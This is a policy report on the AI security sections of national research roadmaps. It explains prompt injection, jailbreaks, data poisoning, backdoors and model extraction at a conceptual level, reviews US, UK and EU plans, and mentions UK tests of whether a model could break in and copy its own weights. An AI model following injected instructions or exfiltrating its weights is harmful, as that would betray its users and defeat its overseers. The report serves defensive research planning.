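# The AI security section of a national AI research roadmap: adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model theft

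## What AI security research covers and what a national roadmap does

AI security research is the study of how people deliberately attack AI systems and how to protect those systems. A national AI research roadmap is a document in which a government sets out what AI research it wants its agencies to fund, usually for the next several years. AI security arguably deserves its own place in a roadmap because AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system gets most of its behaviour from data. Anyone who can tamper with that data, or probe what the system has learned from it, can therefore attack the system in ways that traditional computer security was not designed to prevent.

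Much of AI security is still research rather than settled engineering. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compare the field with cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Most defences are used because they have seemed to work so far, and theorists have begun to find limits on what some common ones can ever achieve.

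### How a model works and where an attacker can act

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In supervised learning, the most familiar way to train one, a developer collects examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs of road signs with the name of each sign. The developer runs the examples through the function, measures how far its answers are from the right ones (the "loss"), and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. After many rounds, the developer tests the model on examples kept out of training and puts it into service. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in a similar way on a much larger scale. Their examples are passages of text, many from the internet, and the task is to predict what comes next. Further training turns the result into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some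 requests.

Training produces a file of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Most users never see the file. They send an input to the developer's servers and get back an output, such as a label, a score or a paragraph of text. Some language models also work as agents, so their output can be an action, such as opening a web page or running a command.

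An attacker can act at four points along this path. Training data often comes from places where strangers can write, especially the open internet. Anyone with access to the service can submit inputs, and an agent also takes in web pages and e-mails that its user did not write. Outputs reveal information about the model and sometimes about its training data. The weights file is valuable in itself, and a thief can copy it. Vassilev and colleagues add the source code, because developers rely on third-party libraries that are often open source.

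### Altered inputs, poisoned data, stolen models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, someone puts a few marks on a stop sign. A human driver still sees a stop sign, but a car's vision model classifies it as a speed limit sign.

For language models, the altered input is text, and the two most important attacks are prompt injection and jailbreaks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user, who is usually the victim. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page where the page's owner has hidden a request for the user's private files. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

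Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Such a filter keeps learning from the mail it receives, so a spammer can send it junk full of words common in business letters until it starts to throw away real business letters.

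A subtler form of poisoning leaves a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A poisoned sign-recognition model might identify every sign correctly except those with a small yellow square in one corner. Ordinary testing will probably miss this because the testers do not know about the square. A backdoor takes more work for the attacker, who usually has to tamper with the training data and later with the inputs, so that the trigger appears.

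There are two ways to steal a model. An attacker can copy the weights file, by breaking into the developer's network or bribing someone who works there. An attacker can also reconstruct the model, or part of it, from its answers to queries, which is called model extraction and requires no break-in. For example, a rival firm could buy an ordinary subscription to a translation service, send it a million sentences, and use the answers to train its own translator. Training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones, but the rival firm would be using the technique without the owner's consent.

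An attack from one family can make an attack from another easier, or sometimes harder. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) surveys research in which poisoning made it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and in which an extracted copy of a model helped attackers craft adversarial examples. In one study, however, a backdoor made later extraction less effective. If a funder issues a separate call for each family, with no overlap, research on these combinations may go unfunded.

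### What the attacker knows

The seriousness of these attacks depends on the attacker, so security researchers state their assumptions in a threat model, which describes who is attacking, what they want, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. The most important assumption is how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more strictly, to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They call the range of cases in between "grey-box", such as when an attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

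Black-box attacks are considered the most practical because they need only the interface that every customer has. White-box attacks require access to the model's internals, such as its weights, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case. Attackers sometimes have this access. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can inspect them, and a thief who copies a secret weights file can do the same.

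Claims about defences depend on the threat model too. Two defences recur in this report. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as a bigger sticker on the stop sign. Defences are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate is weak evidence if the testers used only attacks that predate the defence. A better test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

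### What AI security is not

AI security means protecting AI systems from deliberate attack. People confuse it with three other things, and a roadmap that mixes them up can direct money to the wrong research.

AI security research is most often confused with the use of AI to attack or defend other computers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, is mostly about that use. In one of its cases, from June 2026, an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The attacker was using AI as a tool against conventional software. One of the report's policy options is more research "to enable the safe adoption of AI for cybersecurity", which is a worthwhile aim but would not by itself produce a better defence against data poisoning.

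US officials have previously distinguished securing AI from using AI for security. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), published by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, summarises a 2019 government workshop. Participants treated secure AI systems and AI for network defence as separate needs and called for substantial investment in both. More recently, NIST divided its draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations, into three overlapping areas, of which only the first is security of AI: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

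AI for security and security of AI overlap. Using a machine-learning malware detector to protect a hospital's network is AI for security. Stopping a criminal from disguising malware so that the detector passes it is security of AI, and researchers have shown attacks of this kind on several sorts of malware classifier. A budget line labeled "AI and cybersecurity" could cover both kinds of work or only the first.

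Accidental failure is a related but separate subject. A car can misread a stop sign because snow covers it or because a vandal has altered it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes unintentional failures from intentional adversarial actions, using the example of a message sent over a network. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal most damage from noise on the line. Protecting against someone who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum requires cryptography.

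The same goes for testing. A developer can drive a car through enough winters to estimate how often snow causes an error, but that estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who looks for a pattern that causes an error and then uses it every time. Vassilev and colleagues therefore leave accidental flaws out of their taxonomy.

After something has gone wrong, however, the two can be hard to tell apart, since the first thing anyone sees is a wrong answer. That may be one reason to handle them together at that stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on incidents that covers attacks on AI systems alongside harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which recent US government documents use where earlier ones had "AI".)

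Misuse by a legitimate user is the hardest of the three to separate. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a convincing phishing e-mail and gets one. This is misuse but not an attack on the chatbot, which did for this customer what it would do for any other. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests and the customer found a wording that got round the refusal, the same e-mail, with the same victims, would be the result of a security failure called a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues count attempts to defeat such protections as attacks on AI.

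A roadmap that includes jailbreaks raises a question from outside security, which is what a model should refuse. Governments have not settled on an answer. When the United States and Britain moved in early 2025 to treat AI safety mainly as a security issue, experts warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) that a broad definition could cover models that give out weapons instructions, while a narrow one might leave out concerns such as bias.

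AI security also overlaps with conventional cybersecurity, to which Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that host a model. A roadmap that drew the same boundary would cover model extraction but omit theft of the weights file, which can do at least as much damage. The break-in may use old methods, but the weights are a new kind of target, and how to guard them depends partly on their size, their value and the number of machines that need a copy.

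### What a roadmap is, and what it is not

The main American example of a national roadmap is the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. AIhub's *Latest AI announcements from the US Government include updated strategic plan* (2023) describes it as a roadmap to focus federal investment. The U.S. Code requires such a plan to set goals, priorities and metrics to guide agencies and evaluate how they choose the research that needs federal leadership. An interagency committee must update it at least every three years.

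Any national roadmap depends on a view of what public money is for. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) describes the federal role as work on challenges "that other sectors will not address on their own". Only some AI security work fits that description. A company has every reason to guard its own model weights, but less reason to pay for a shared test of defences that its competitors would also use.

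A roadmap usually appropriates no money. In the United States, Congress does that each year. Even the White House science office, which helps set research priorities, gets its regular budget through an annual appropriations act, according to a House Science Committee (2026) hearing charter. A roadmap also does not normally bind companies. It can affect them indirectly, for instance if an agency writes the roadmap's priorities into grant terms, but a duty to protect model weights or report attacks has to come from a law or a contract.

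Governments publish several similar-looking kinds of document, and a section on AI security has to fit the kind it appears in. A research plan, such as the American strategic plan, sets out the research questions the country needs to answer, and it can look many years ahead.

An action plan assigns tasks. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, a July 2026 memorandum to the heads of federal agencies, Kratsios and Vought (2026) ask the largest research agencies for action plans on how they run their programmes. Each plan must name specific actions, timelines and the offices responsible. The US AI Action Plan includes a task of this kind for AI security, which is to create a centre for sharing information about threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. A research goal such as understanding how backdoors survive further training would not fit in an action plan, because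 no office could report it done by a given date.

The memorandum is a third kind of document, a budget-priority memo. In it, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Vought, the budget director, list priorities for agencies "to consider, as appropriate" when they draw up their requests for fiscal year 2028. The memo covers one budget cycle and allocates no money. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published a month later, distinguishes the memo's budget priorities from its own guidance on how to organise federally funded research for national security. An agency can follow both documents without requesting any money for AI security.

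Orders are firmer than a roadmap. In June 2026 President Trump directed national security agencies to guard frontier models (the most capable ones) and the data centres behind them against foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Officials must therefore protect these systems now, but the directive does not settle which research would improve that protection.

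Only a funded programme pays researchers, through an agency that has a budget, issues a call for proposals and awards grants or contracts. Making a subject a high priority does not guarantee that total research funding will grow. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that pledge in the same week that the president's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Before anyone works on a research question in a roadmap, an agency has to include it in a budget request, the legislature has to approve the money, and officials have to write the question into a call. The people at each step may know little about AI security. If the question does not specify the attacker, the system and the result that would count as an answer, they will have to decide these themselves.

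## Reviewing precedent: AI security in United States research plans, 2016 to 2026

The United States has published federal AI research plans since 2016, and most of them mention attacks on AI systems. Anyone drafting a new section can therefore check what earlier ones contained and, in a few cases, what resulted from them. The points to compare are where security appears in each document, how much text covers it, which attacks the document names, and whether it includes research questions, milestones or funding.

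### The 2016 plan and its 2019 update

The first national plan was *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The fourth of its seven strategies is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The council divided that strategy into explainability, trust, verification, security against attacks and long-term safety. The plan covers attacks in one paragraph of about 160 words.

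Only one of those sentences describes particular attacks on AI. It covers contaminated training data, modified algorithms, and subtle changes to an object that stop a system from recognising it, such as prosthetics that fool face recognition. The last two sentences are about using AI in cyber defence, so the first plan already mixed the security of AI with the use of AI for security. The example is a DARPA contest in which AI agents analysed and countered cyberattacks.

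The paragraph would not help an agency decide what to fund first. That was partly deliberate, because the officials who signed the cover letter left research agendas to the agencies, each with its own mission and budget. The council recommended that agencies agree on a framework for carrying out the plan and said new funding programmes "may need to be established". It also suggested a working group on AI. That group existed by 2023, when NITRD described the group's job as coordinating AI research and reporting what agencies invest in it.

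The 2016 plan also describes standardized testing, a method that would have suited AI security. The National Science and Technology Council credited NIST's face-recognition tests, which began in 1993, with greatly improving the technology. The tests gave developers a standard set of photographs and a common way to evaluate results. The council wanted similar tests in other areas of AI but did not propose one for resistance to attack.

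The National Science and Technology Council updated its plan three years later with *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). The government had received nearly 50 responses to a request for comments, and none called for removing a strategy, so the council kept all seven and added an eighth on partnerships. Under the fourth strategy, it reprinted the 2016 paragraph on attacks almost word for word and added more than 500 words of new text on safety and security before it.

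The new text describes attacks more clearly. The council wrote that people can make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", and gave an attack for each: adversarial examples, data poisoning and model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer information about its training data, such as a patient's medical details. The council acknowledged that technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive".

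The update also comes closer to a research question than the 2016 plan did. The National Science and Technology Council called for research that "systematically explores the space of adversaries" and for algorithms with provable guarantees of robustness against whole classes of them. A funder could recognise such a result, since a proof either covers a stated class of attackers or does not. But the council did not choose the classes, say how strong a guarantee would be useful, or set a date.

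A sidebar in the update lists three new programmes, one for each attack in the council's sentence. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced two of them in December 2018. TrojAI was about backdoors, and SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) was about models that reveal private training data. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced the third, GARD, in February 2019. It was about inputs that deceive a model.

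### The community roadmap and its milestones

Two months after the update, researchers outside government published a roadmap with a more demanding format. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) presented the results of three workshops organised by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and the Computing Community Consortium, part of the Computing Research Association. The National Science Foundation supported the work, but agencies did not have to follow its advice.

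In this format, the discussion of each research topic ends with a "stretch goal", an ambitious description of what AI should be able to do by 2040, followed by milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years (5, 10 and 20 for some topics). Two examples from the machine-learning chapter are data provenance, meaning records of how people selected, measured and labelled a dataset, and middleware, the shared software that connects a robot's sensors, planning and movement.

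| | Data provenance | Middleware for robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | At least two disciplines have helped to develop provenance standards | Next-generation middleware is in wide use, with testing standards for real-world conditions |
| 10 years | Most scientific and engineering fields have adopted standards, and at least two have shared data repositories that meet them | Industry has adopted "robust security and safety standards" for AI applications that use the middleware |
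| 15 or 20 years | Leading machine-learning toolkits support the standards, and most fields have shared repositories (15 years) | Many privacy-preserving applications work across different robots (20 years) |
| Stretch goal for 2040 | Virtually all commercial machine-learning systems use provenance information | Robots use AI applications portably, safely and securely, and users trust them |

An outsider could check the early provenance milestones by counting fields. The ten-year milestone for middleware, the chapter's only explicit one on security, is harder to judge because it does not specify which attacks a "robust" standard must cover. Some milestones also depend on people other than researchers. The ten-year milestone for explainable models is that they be required in all high-risk applications, which would take a decision by regulators or buyers.

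The chapter describes attacks more fully than the 2016 plan does. The Computing Research Association's contributors listed four "threats to trust" in machine learning, the third of which is adversarial attack. They described attackers poisoning training data, tampering with the learning software, and altering inputs after training. They noted that an error in a face-recognition system might let an intruder into a restricted building.

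The contributors thought that a developer with complete control of a system and its data could avoid most cyberattacks, but they doubted that such control was possible in many settings, since data comes from the outside world. They also wanted algorithms with a margin of safety, similar to the way engineers design a bridge to hold somewhat more than its expected load. They suggested that models with simpler dependencies on their inputs might be harder to fool.

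The contributors set milestones for provenance, explanation, uncertainty and AI in markets, but none for resistance to attack. Provenance records would help someone trace poisoned data, and the stretch goal for markets includes robustness to "malevolent interventions", but a funder could not use either to judge whether defences were improving.

One of the chapter's scenarios has the same gap. A city is using AI to evacuate 10 million people before a hurricane when a hostile state releases malware against automated cars and spreads false information through social media bots. The research challenges listed for this scenario would all arise without an attacker. They concern changes in traffic and online behaviour, the difficulty of testing on records of past evacuations, and whether drivers will trust the system's instructions.

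The wider recommendations contain little about security either. In their executive summary, Gil and Selman refer repeatedly to concerns about the security and vulnerability of AI systems, but they propose general research infrastructure and training, including multi-university centres with ten years of funding and about 100 faculty members. None of the proposed centres is specifically for security.

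### A workshop and a commission

The federal workshop on AI and cybersecurity took place on 4–6 June 2019, about two weeks before officials signed off the 2019 update, and the report followed in 2020. NITRD's summary includes the participants' call for investment and lists what securing AI would involve: secure training, defence of models against adversarial inputs and reconnaissance, and ways to verify robustness, fairness and privacy. Reconnaissance means probing a system to learn about it, and an attacker must do something similar to extract a model.

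NITRD also asked what it means for an AI system to "be secure". A funder needs at least a working answer to know whether a programme has succeeded. One fairly concrete proposal in the summary is a shared collection of AI systems, models and datasets for research, teaching and validation, though the summary gives no budget or date for it.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had more political weight. Congress created it in 2018, and its 15 members included current and former leaders of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It published its 756-page final report in March 2021. *AI Security*, by Siva Kumar and Anderson, quotes the commission's warning that the threat "is not hypothetical" and that attacks were already affecting commercial systems.

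Siva Kumar and Anderson, who have carried out some such attacks themselves, give several examples that researchers have demonstrated, in the same or nearly the same form, against commercial models. In one, a competitor uses extraction to replicate, for $2,000, a model that cost millions of dollars to develop. In another, an automated bank teller reads a $900 cheque as a $100 one. They also describe a real case of poisoning. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch because it had learned to imitate the racist messages users flooded it with.

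By Siva Kumar and Anderson's count, more than 19 of the commission's recommendations went into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. They also credit the commission with persuading Congress to give more resources to the Defense Department's experts on testing AI. But they think agencies were much quicker to follow its advice to adopt AI than its advice to secure it. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and they were promoting a book on attacks on AI when they wrote it.

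They also cite David Evans, a computer security researcher at the University of Virginia, who told them that protection in an operating system is acceptable only if an attack has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of succeeding. They report that attacks succeed about half the time against machine-learning models built with the best available methods for robustness. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each depends on what the attacker may do. Still, they are far enough apart that a research plan could set a numerical target between them, and the security text of the strategic plans does not contain one.

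### The 2023 update

NITRD's May 2023 update has nine strategies. The fourth still covers safety and security, but now in separate parts. The security part has four paragraphs and about 340 words, roughly twice the length of the 2016 paragraph. NITRD described AI security as an independent field of study alongside AI and cybersecurity.

NITRD defined safety as preventing a system from producing new harm, and security as monitoring a system's integrity. This definition of security is too narrow for a roadmap. Copying a model's weights breaches confidentiality without affecting integrity, as does model inversion, which NITRD nevertheless included among the attacks.

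Most of the other attacks in the update also appeared in the 2016 and 2019 plans: poisoning, altered physical objects, and changes to sounds or images that people cannot perceive. NITRD added attacks on the supply chain. Developers rely on only a few tools to build AI systems, so someone who compromised one of those tools could reach many systems. NITRD also called for research to support red teaming, in which trusted testers act as attackers. The update does not mention prompt injection or jailbreaks, although ChatGPT had been public for almost six months by then.

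NITRD described data poisoning as the manipulation of "training or input data", which would include adversarial examples. If an official used that description in a call for proposals, a team could win a grant for work on poisoning without studying training data.

NITRD raised the central question of how much testing is enough before anyone deploys a system that is unpredictable or hard to explain. This is a good question for a funder, but it needs separate answers for accidents and attacks, and NITRD asked it about both together.

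The part on security does not repeat the 2019 call for provable guarantees against classes of attackers. The nearest equivalent is formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a system meets its specification, and NITRD placed it in the part on safety.

### From plans to lists of priorities, 2025 and 2026

The next documents are broader policy papers that cover research on attacks in much less detail. One item in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave DARPA the lead on a development programme for interpretability, control and robustness, working with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Interpretability research aims to explain why a model produces its outputs, and control research aims to keep a system within limits that people set. Naming a lead agency went further than the strategic plans,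 which had left each agency to choose its own research.

The White House included AI security again in its memo on research priorities for fiscal 2027. The first of the memo's five priorities, leadership in critical and emerging technologies, includes four areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research. The third covers interpretability and control, and the fourth is "AI adversarial robustness, resilience, and security". The memo's only other reference to the subject is a mention of better ways to measure robustness and other qualities. It specifies no attacks, funding amounts or milestones for this area. An official could still cite the phrase in a budget request to show that work on attacks matched the president's priorities.

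The memo for fiscal 2028 omits that line. Kratsios and Vought issued it in July 2026, and its 14 pages of priorities don't mention adversarial robustness, the security of AI systems or interpretability. They wrote a good deal about AI, mainly as a tool for other sciences. Their central AI priority is the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. They contrasted the mission with crowding into areas of AI research that already have abundant private capital.

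Unfamiliarity with AI security is unlikely to explain the omission, because Kratsios also signed the cover letter of the 2019 update, which has more text on the subject than either of the other strategic plans.

Agencies can still fund AI security research. Kratsios and Vought told them to favour foundational research and projects that industry is unlikely to pursue, and their list for mathematics and computer science includes algorithms, cryptography and the mathematics of optimisation. A proposal on provable robustness could plausibly fit there. They also recommended "gap maps", which compare an agency's grants with the unsolved problems in its field. Such a map might show, for example, that an agency funds almost nothing on backdoors. But the agency would have to make its own case for AI security, because no line in the memo calls for it.

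A month later, AI security was back on a federal list, in an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*. The appendix lists 14 critical and emerging technologies, one of which is AI and autonomy. Its 12 subfields include "Adversarial robustness and AI security", interpretability and control, and the identification and authentication of autonomous agents. AI-enabled cyber capabilities, which the 2016 plan had covered in the same paragraph as AI security, appear under a different technology, information management and cybersecurity.

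Including a subfield on this list may have little effect. The White House told relevant agencies to keep a "dedicated focus" on American leadership in the 14 technologies, but it described the subfields only as examples of what each technology covers. An agency could therefore satisfy the instruction on AI and autonomy by working only on drones.

The strategy also has a chapter on protecting technology from foreign theft. Its main measures are closer vetting of research partners, screening of foreign investment, and controls on exports and data. These might keep a hostile government from buying into an AI company or placing someone in a laboratory, but they would do little to stop a customer from extracting a model through its public interface. Preventing such extraction is a research problem.

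The Action Plan also promised a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, with interpretability, control and robustness as priorities. The new plan does not appear to have come out. Neither the July memo nor the August strategy mentions it, although both cite other plans, including a fusion roadmap and the Action Plan. The last update dates from May 2023, and the U.S. Code requires one every three years, so the next was due by May 2026.

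The White House has said that more detailed plans will follow for the technologies on its list, and that these should account for how competitors might respond. A plan for AI could supply some of what is missing. For now, the 2023 update seems to be the latest national AI research plan with its own text on AI security.

### What was repeated, what was dropped and what led to a programme

All three strategic plans cover poisoned data and altered inputs and call for more research, but none explains what earlier research had achieved. By May 2023, GARD and TrojAI had been public for more than four years, so NITRD could have described which defences had held up and which had failed, but its text on security discusses neither programme. Without that information, each new plan had to begin again with a general description of the problem.

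The most precise request, for provable guarantees against classes of attackers, appeared in only one edition, and the budget priority lasted one year. The amount of text also fell, from more than 500 words in 2019 to six in the fiscal 2027 memo, partly because the first document is a long plan and the second a short memo. The absence of those six words from the fiscal 2028 memo is better evidence of lower priority, because both documents are budget memos.

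The security text in all three editions of the strategic plan omits model theft, whether by copying the weights or by extraction. It also omits prompt injection, though the first two editions came out before chatbots were in wide use. Backdoors appear only through the name of the TrojAI programme. A new section that took its list of attacks from the old plans would have the same gaps.

The programmes most likely to have resulted from a plan are SAILS, TrojAI and GARD, which IARPA and DARPA announced 26 to 28 months after the 2016 plan. The 2019 update cannot have prompted them, because they were already under way when the National Science and Technology Council listed them. The 2016 paragraph might have helped prompt them, but it has too little detail to have shaped their design.

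Another possible explanation is that the paragraph simply reflected interests that IARPA and DARPA already had. The National Science and Technology Council lists Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, and John Launchbury of DARPA as members of the task force behind the 2016 plan. Both agencies also had money to spend, and they built each programme around one kind of attack, whereas the plan listed several. The Action Plan's assignment to DARPA comes closest to repeating those conditions. The practical lesson for someone drafting a new section is to involve an agency with a research budget early and to write at least one question narrow enough for it to fund.

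## Reviewing precedent: AI security research in other countries' plans

Britain and the European Union have gone further than the American strategic plans in committing people or money to research on attacks against AI. The British government has set up two bodies that work on the subject. The EU held a grant competition on it in 2026, and an EU law requires developers of some AI systems to guard against particular kinds of attack. Most of these arrangements are too new to judge by results, but a drafter can compare which attacks they cover, who does the work, what it costs and how to tell whether it has succeeded.

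### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The trade association techUK reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) that the new name came with a stronger focus on security risks, and that the government released the institute's research agenda on 6 May 2025.

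The institute employs researchers recruited from AI companies and universities, and describes them as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its agenda is therefore mainly a plan for its own staff, whereas the American strategic plans set out work for many agencies.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers eleven areas. Most concern harm that someone might do with a capable AI system, or that the system might do by itself, including cyberattacks, crime and the manipulation of people. Only one area, Safeguard Analysis, is mainly about attacks on AI systems, so less of the institute's work is about protecting AI than its name suggests.

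Under Safeguard Analysis, the institute lists jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and model poisoning, which it defines as direct tampering with a model's weights. It also lists the misuse of open-weight models, whose published weights allow anyone to retrain them until they no longer refuse harmful requests. The institute is studying whether feasible solutions to this problem exist. This is a good question for a public laboratory, because even a well-supported "no" would give a government reason not to rely on such protections.

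Some of the objectives are specific enough to test. The institute wants methods that remove a narrow harmful capability from a model without degrading its other abilities. A tester could measure whether the model has lost the capability and how well it now does on ordinary tasks. The institute also wants realistic trials of safeguards that measure their cost and the inconvenience to users. If an e-mail assistant blocked every hidden instruction by asking its user to approve every step, its attack success rate would be zero, but few people would put up with it.

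Two other projects measure attackers as well as models. In one, the institute studies how people's background, training and teamwork affect their ability to jailbreak a model. The other is a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws. Members of the public try to plant instructions in data that an AI agent will read. Results from these projects could replace some of the guesses about attackers' abilities that threat models often rely on.

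The institute probably also has access that a university would find hard to get, because it is part of government. It tests the safeguards of frontier models before release, and it has attacked early versions of Constitutional Classifiers, which the AI company Anthropic developed to stop jailbreaks.

In the AI Security Institute's agenda, model theft appears mostly in the areas on autonomous systems and control, where the thief is an AI system. The institute plans to test, possibly on simulated networks with different levels of protection, whether a model could break into a developer's infrastructure and copy the weights. Those simulations might also help developers defend against human thieves. The agenda does not mention model extraction through queries, but the institute keeps some objectives secret because they are sensitive, so it may still be working on this.

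The institute presents its objectives as a sample of topics that may change, and gives no dates or targets for them. That flexibility suits a field where the main attacks change quickly, but outsiders cannot tell from the agenda whether work on prompt injection, for example, is on schedule.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £240 million over the following four years, or £60 million a year. That is an annual cut of about 9 per cent from the 2025/26 level before inflation, but having a planned budget to 2030 means the institute can hire people for projects that last several years. DSIT gives one figure for the whole institute, so the share that goes to Safeguard Analysis is unclear.

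### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain's other research body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), began in November 2024 with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund. The AI Security Institute gets about seven times as much in a single year. The government did not specify in LASR's launch announcement how long the money was meant to last. Sims, in *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research*, described a "catalytic" model in which the government invests first and invites industry to add more.

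The laboratory is a partnership whose members include the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, an innovation company. Sims also lists GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which presumably has information about real attackers that academics lack.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* gives the laboratory's mission as reducing risks "to and from AI". Risks from AI include its use in cyberattacks, and the AI Security Institute works with LASR to identify how AI might help attackers cause serious harm. Despite its name, the laboratory therefore spends part of its effort on the use of AI against other systems.

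LASR's invitations to researchers and companies are narrower than its mission. In March 2026 it invited applications on the security of the AI supply chain, after an earlier invitation on AI infrastructure. The supply-chain theme covers hidden risks in pre-trained models and the software they depend on. For example, a developer who downloads a pre-trained model might import a backdoor with it. Reviewers can compare applications more easily when they all address the same problem.

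LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists four aims for the laboratory: to connect academia, industry and government, to strengthen secure practice, to build shared insight and to help commercialise research. None has a target. Commercialisation would be the easiest to measure, by counting companies founded or products sold, but sales would not prove that the products stop attacks.

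DSIT also commissioned a review of peer-reviewed work on AI security since 2020 to find out which subjects researchers neglect. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* describes how the university's team used data-driven methods to identify more than 9,100 sources, extract their themes and measure the gaps. The team found five areas that need more research. The first is data integrity, which data poisoning undermines.

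The review resembles the "gap maps" that Kratsios and Vought recommended to American agencies, but it covers the world's literature instead of one agency's grants. It gives a drafter better grounds for choosing topics than a general description of threats would. However, work on the newest attacks often appears first as preprints, which a search of peer-reviewed literature would miss. A subject may also have few papers because few people think it matters.

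### ENISA's research agenda of 2023

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research* (Ntalampiras, Misuraca and Rossel, 2023) in June 2023. The report describes attacks on AI well, but its list of research needs largely omits them. It sorts the attacks into four groups: exploiting flaws in open-source machine-learning libraries, poisoning training data, adversarial examples, and reverse-engineering a model through its public interface. The last group includes model stealing, which the security text of the American strategic plans omits. Prompt injection is missing, probably because most of the work dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

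They also identified a general weakness in defences against adversarial examples. Most were ad hoc and assumed the defender knew the type of attack in advance, because the range of possible attacks is so large. An obvious research question is how well a defence can do against an attack its designers did not anticipate.

That question is not among the five research needs listed at the end. Ntalampiras and colleagues proposed test beds for machine-learning tools used in cybersecurity, AI-based penetration testing (simulated break-ins to find weaknesses), training for practitioners, an observatory of threats, and frameworks for assessing privacy and confidentiality. They labelled the test beds, penetration testing and observatory "AI for cybersecurity". The privacy frameworks come closest to protecting AI itself, but none of the five needs is specifically about poisoning, adversarial examples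 or model stealing.

The study's scope probably explains this. It covered both AI for cybersecurity and the security of AI, but little about the security of AI remained in the final list.

The format of ENISA's list of research needs is more useful than the list itself. For each need, ENISA stated the objectives, who should do the research and who would benefit, and noted existing research. It gave no costs, deadlines or tests of success, and the objective for training does little more than repeat the name of the need. ENISA also left the needs unranked because it sets priorities in a separate annual exercise that takes account of policy and funding.

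In 2022, ENISA also reviewed 44 projects, programmes and initiatives on AI and cybersecurity, most of them EU-funded, to find out whether the investment had helped Europe make progress. According to Ntalampiras and colleagues, the majority focused on machine learning, which might reflect market demand or funders' neglect of other kinds of AI. Sorting projects by technique cannot show the reason for this focus or whether AI systems have become harder to attack.

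### Horizon Europe's call on secure AI

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has since added a topic on protecting AI, called SecureAI. In the *Work Programme 2026-2027 Civil Security for Society*, the European Commission budgeted €21.2 million for it and expected to fund four or five projects at €3 million to €4 million each. SecureAI was the largest of three topics in a €56.2 million cybersecurity call. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) opened the call in March, with a deadline of 15 September.

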